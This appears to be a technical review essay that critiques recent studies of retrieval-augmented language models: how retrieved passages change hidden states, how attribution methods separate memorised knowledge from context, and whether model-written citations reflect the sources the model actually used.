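*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) studies how a document affects the model's internal state instead of its attention. Yeh and Li tested larger and newer models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next 80B) on 200 questions from each of four datasets. For each model, they called a question easy if the model answered it correctly without documents and hard if it didn't. They then recorded the last layer's vector at the final token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

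Random documents moved this vector a long way, while relevant ones left it close to where it was with no document. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mainly confirm knowledge already stored in the model, and that they often have too little effect on hard questions.

The accuracy figures don't support the second half of this. A document can evidently supply the answer while barely moving this vector. The hard questions are, by definition, the ones the models failed without documents. With one relevant document, the models correctly answered 62 to 81% of them on the three datasets of factual questions, and 35 to 44% on a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Some of that could be luck on a second attempt, but not much. The base version of Gemma 3, which rarely declines to answer, got 52.5% of the hard questions from one dataset right with a relevant document and 15.6% with a random one.

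The distance may largely reflect what kind of reply the model is about to give. Given a random document, Gemma 3 declined to answer 97.6% of the easy questions from the same dataset, all of which it could answer without a document. In the base version, which answered 89.4% of them correctly, the large shift mostly disappeared. The vectors that precede "Paris" and "Rome", two short answers to the same question, may well be closer to each other than to the vector that precedes a refusal. Even where the shift was small, a simple classifier could detect with high accuracy whether the model had received a relevant document.

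"Confirmation" is a reasonable description for easy questions, but the evidence for it is mixed. If relevant documents confirm what is in a model's memory, they should raise its confidence in answers it gets right with or without them. They raised it significantly in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Yeh and Li also found that the vectors with and without a relevant document are far apart in the middle layers and then converge. They interpret the convergence as a sign that later layers rely more on parametric knowledge. But when a model gives the same answer either way, the vectors should converge in the last layers whichever source the answer came from, because those layers are producing the same words.

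### When memory and passage agree

The hardest case is when the retrieved passage and the model's memory agree. This must be very common in practice, since much of what people look up is also in the training data. If both contain the year 1932, deleting the passage still leaves a copy in the model's parameters.

Changing the passage helps a little. If someone edits A to give 1940 and the model answers "1940", the answer clearly depends on A's content in the edited prompt. Pham and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity when they falsified graphs, even for questions the model probably didn't need the graph to answer. But the edit turns an agreement between A and the model's memory into a conflict, and the model may handle the two differently. It might rely on memory unless the passage contradicts it.

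Some evidence suggests that models use the passage even when they could answer from memory. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false sentence about a country's capital, it gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. It also stopped recalling that answer from the country's name and copied it from the true sentence. The test used one small model and put a false sentence in every prompt, so the result may not hold when a passage only repeats a fact the model has memorized.

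Trinh and colleagues deliberately made some of the retrieved text agree with the models' memory. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six segments of text. Three segments come from documents they used to fine-tune the models, so that knowledge is in the weights as well as in the prompt. The other three come from documents they held back. The fine-tuning worked, raising accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

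They then ranked the segments with four attribution methods, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and gives most of its weight to the top places.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
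| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These numbers indicate less similarity than they seem to, because two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.32 on average with the setting that Trinh and colleagues used. Several of the rankings before and after fine-tuning therefore had almost nothing in common.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the methods are meant to measure. Trinh and colleagues argue that a segment that supports the answer should keep its score when the model also learns the fact. That is reasonable for a measure of support, but a measure of influence should change, because a model that has learned the fact depends less on the text. Fine-tuning can also change the model's answer, and a segment that supports the old answer may not support the new one. Without a comparison between repeated runs on the same model, it's also unclear how much of the disagreement is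 noise.

All three methods other than TokenShapley also scored lower after fine-tuning. Part of the drop may come from the scale. Trinh and colleagues describe their version of ContextCite as fitting log probabilities, while the original fits log-odds. In the bridge table, learning the date would cut A's effect from 0.57 to 0.04 in log probability but leave it at 2 in log-odds. But the scale can't explain why rankings changed for a method that deletes one segment at a time, because both scales put single deletions in the same order.

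In a second test, the methods had to label each segment as coming from the model's weights or from the context. Trinh and colleagues limited the test to questions that a model could answer without context only after fine-tuning. TokenShapley with Llama 3 8B scored highest, at 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

None of the methods was designed for this task, so Trinh and colleagues had to add rules to turn scores into labels. For two of the methods, a segment counts as context if it gets more than an equal share of the total score, and as knowledge from the weights otherwise. But an irrelevant segment also gets a low score. The correct labels also record which collection a segment came from, not which source the model used for its answer. The result shows that a single influence score can't distinguish a segment the model already knew from one that didn't matter, as expected from the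 first row of the bridge table.

Trinh and colleagues describe all four methods as based on removing text, although TokenShapley computes its scores from the model's internal states. They tested no method that uses attention weights. AT2, which scores passages by weighting attention heads, probably shares the weakness because it learns its coefficients from the effects of deletions, but no experiment confirms this. AT2 might also err in the opposite direction. Its coefficients are the same for every prompt, so if the heads attend to a passage just as strongly when the model already knows the fact, AT2 will give the passage full credit.

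### Citations that the model writes

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources with a marker such as "[1]" after a statement. Unlike citations derived from attention weights, these markers are part of the text the model generates. Readers tend to take them as a record of where the answer came from.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the model used the source to produce the statement. If a model answers from memory and cites a document that happens to agree, the reader can still verify the claim against the document, but would be wrong to infer that the model did so.

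van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, investigated how one model, Llama 3.1 8B, decides whether to cite. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a one-sentence document, either "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. The prompt told the model to cite only information it got from the document. At the end of the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

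Next they copied internal vectors between the run with the relevant document and the run with the irrelevant one. If $D$ is the preference for the bracket, the effect of copying a vector into the irrelevant run is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model becomes as inclined to cite as it was with the relevant document.

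The question is identical in both runs, but copying the vector at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or suppress the citation. That vector seems to carry a signal that the same name appears in the document. Many heads and feed-forward layers, especially in layers 10 to 20, then pass the signal on. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring one component typically recovered only 10 to 30%.

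The vector at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive sites, although late layers do gather the signals there. One would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide to cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

Their interventions support this separation. Increasing the output of the components that favour citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Reducing the output of the components that citing depends on to 60% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. If developers can turn citing up or down while the answers stay the same, a citation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

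Amplifying the same components helped somewhat on HotpotQA, where the model had to cite exactly the right set of documents. The number of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, which is a large relative gain but still a very poor result, at under 2%.

The study covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and the detailed analysis uses one short sentence template. Copying vectors identifies locations in the model but not the paths between them, and van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than they appear to. The irrelevant sentences were about a different subject, so a matching name was the easiest way to tell the two conditions apart. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a better test, because a model that only matches names should still cite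 it.
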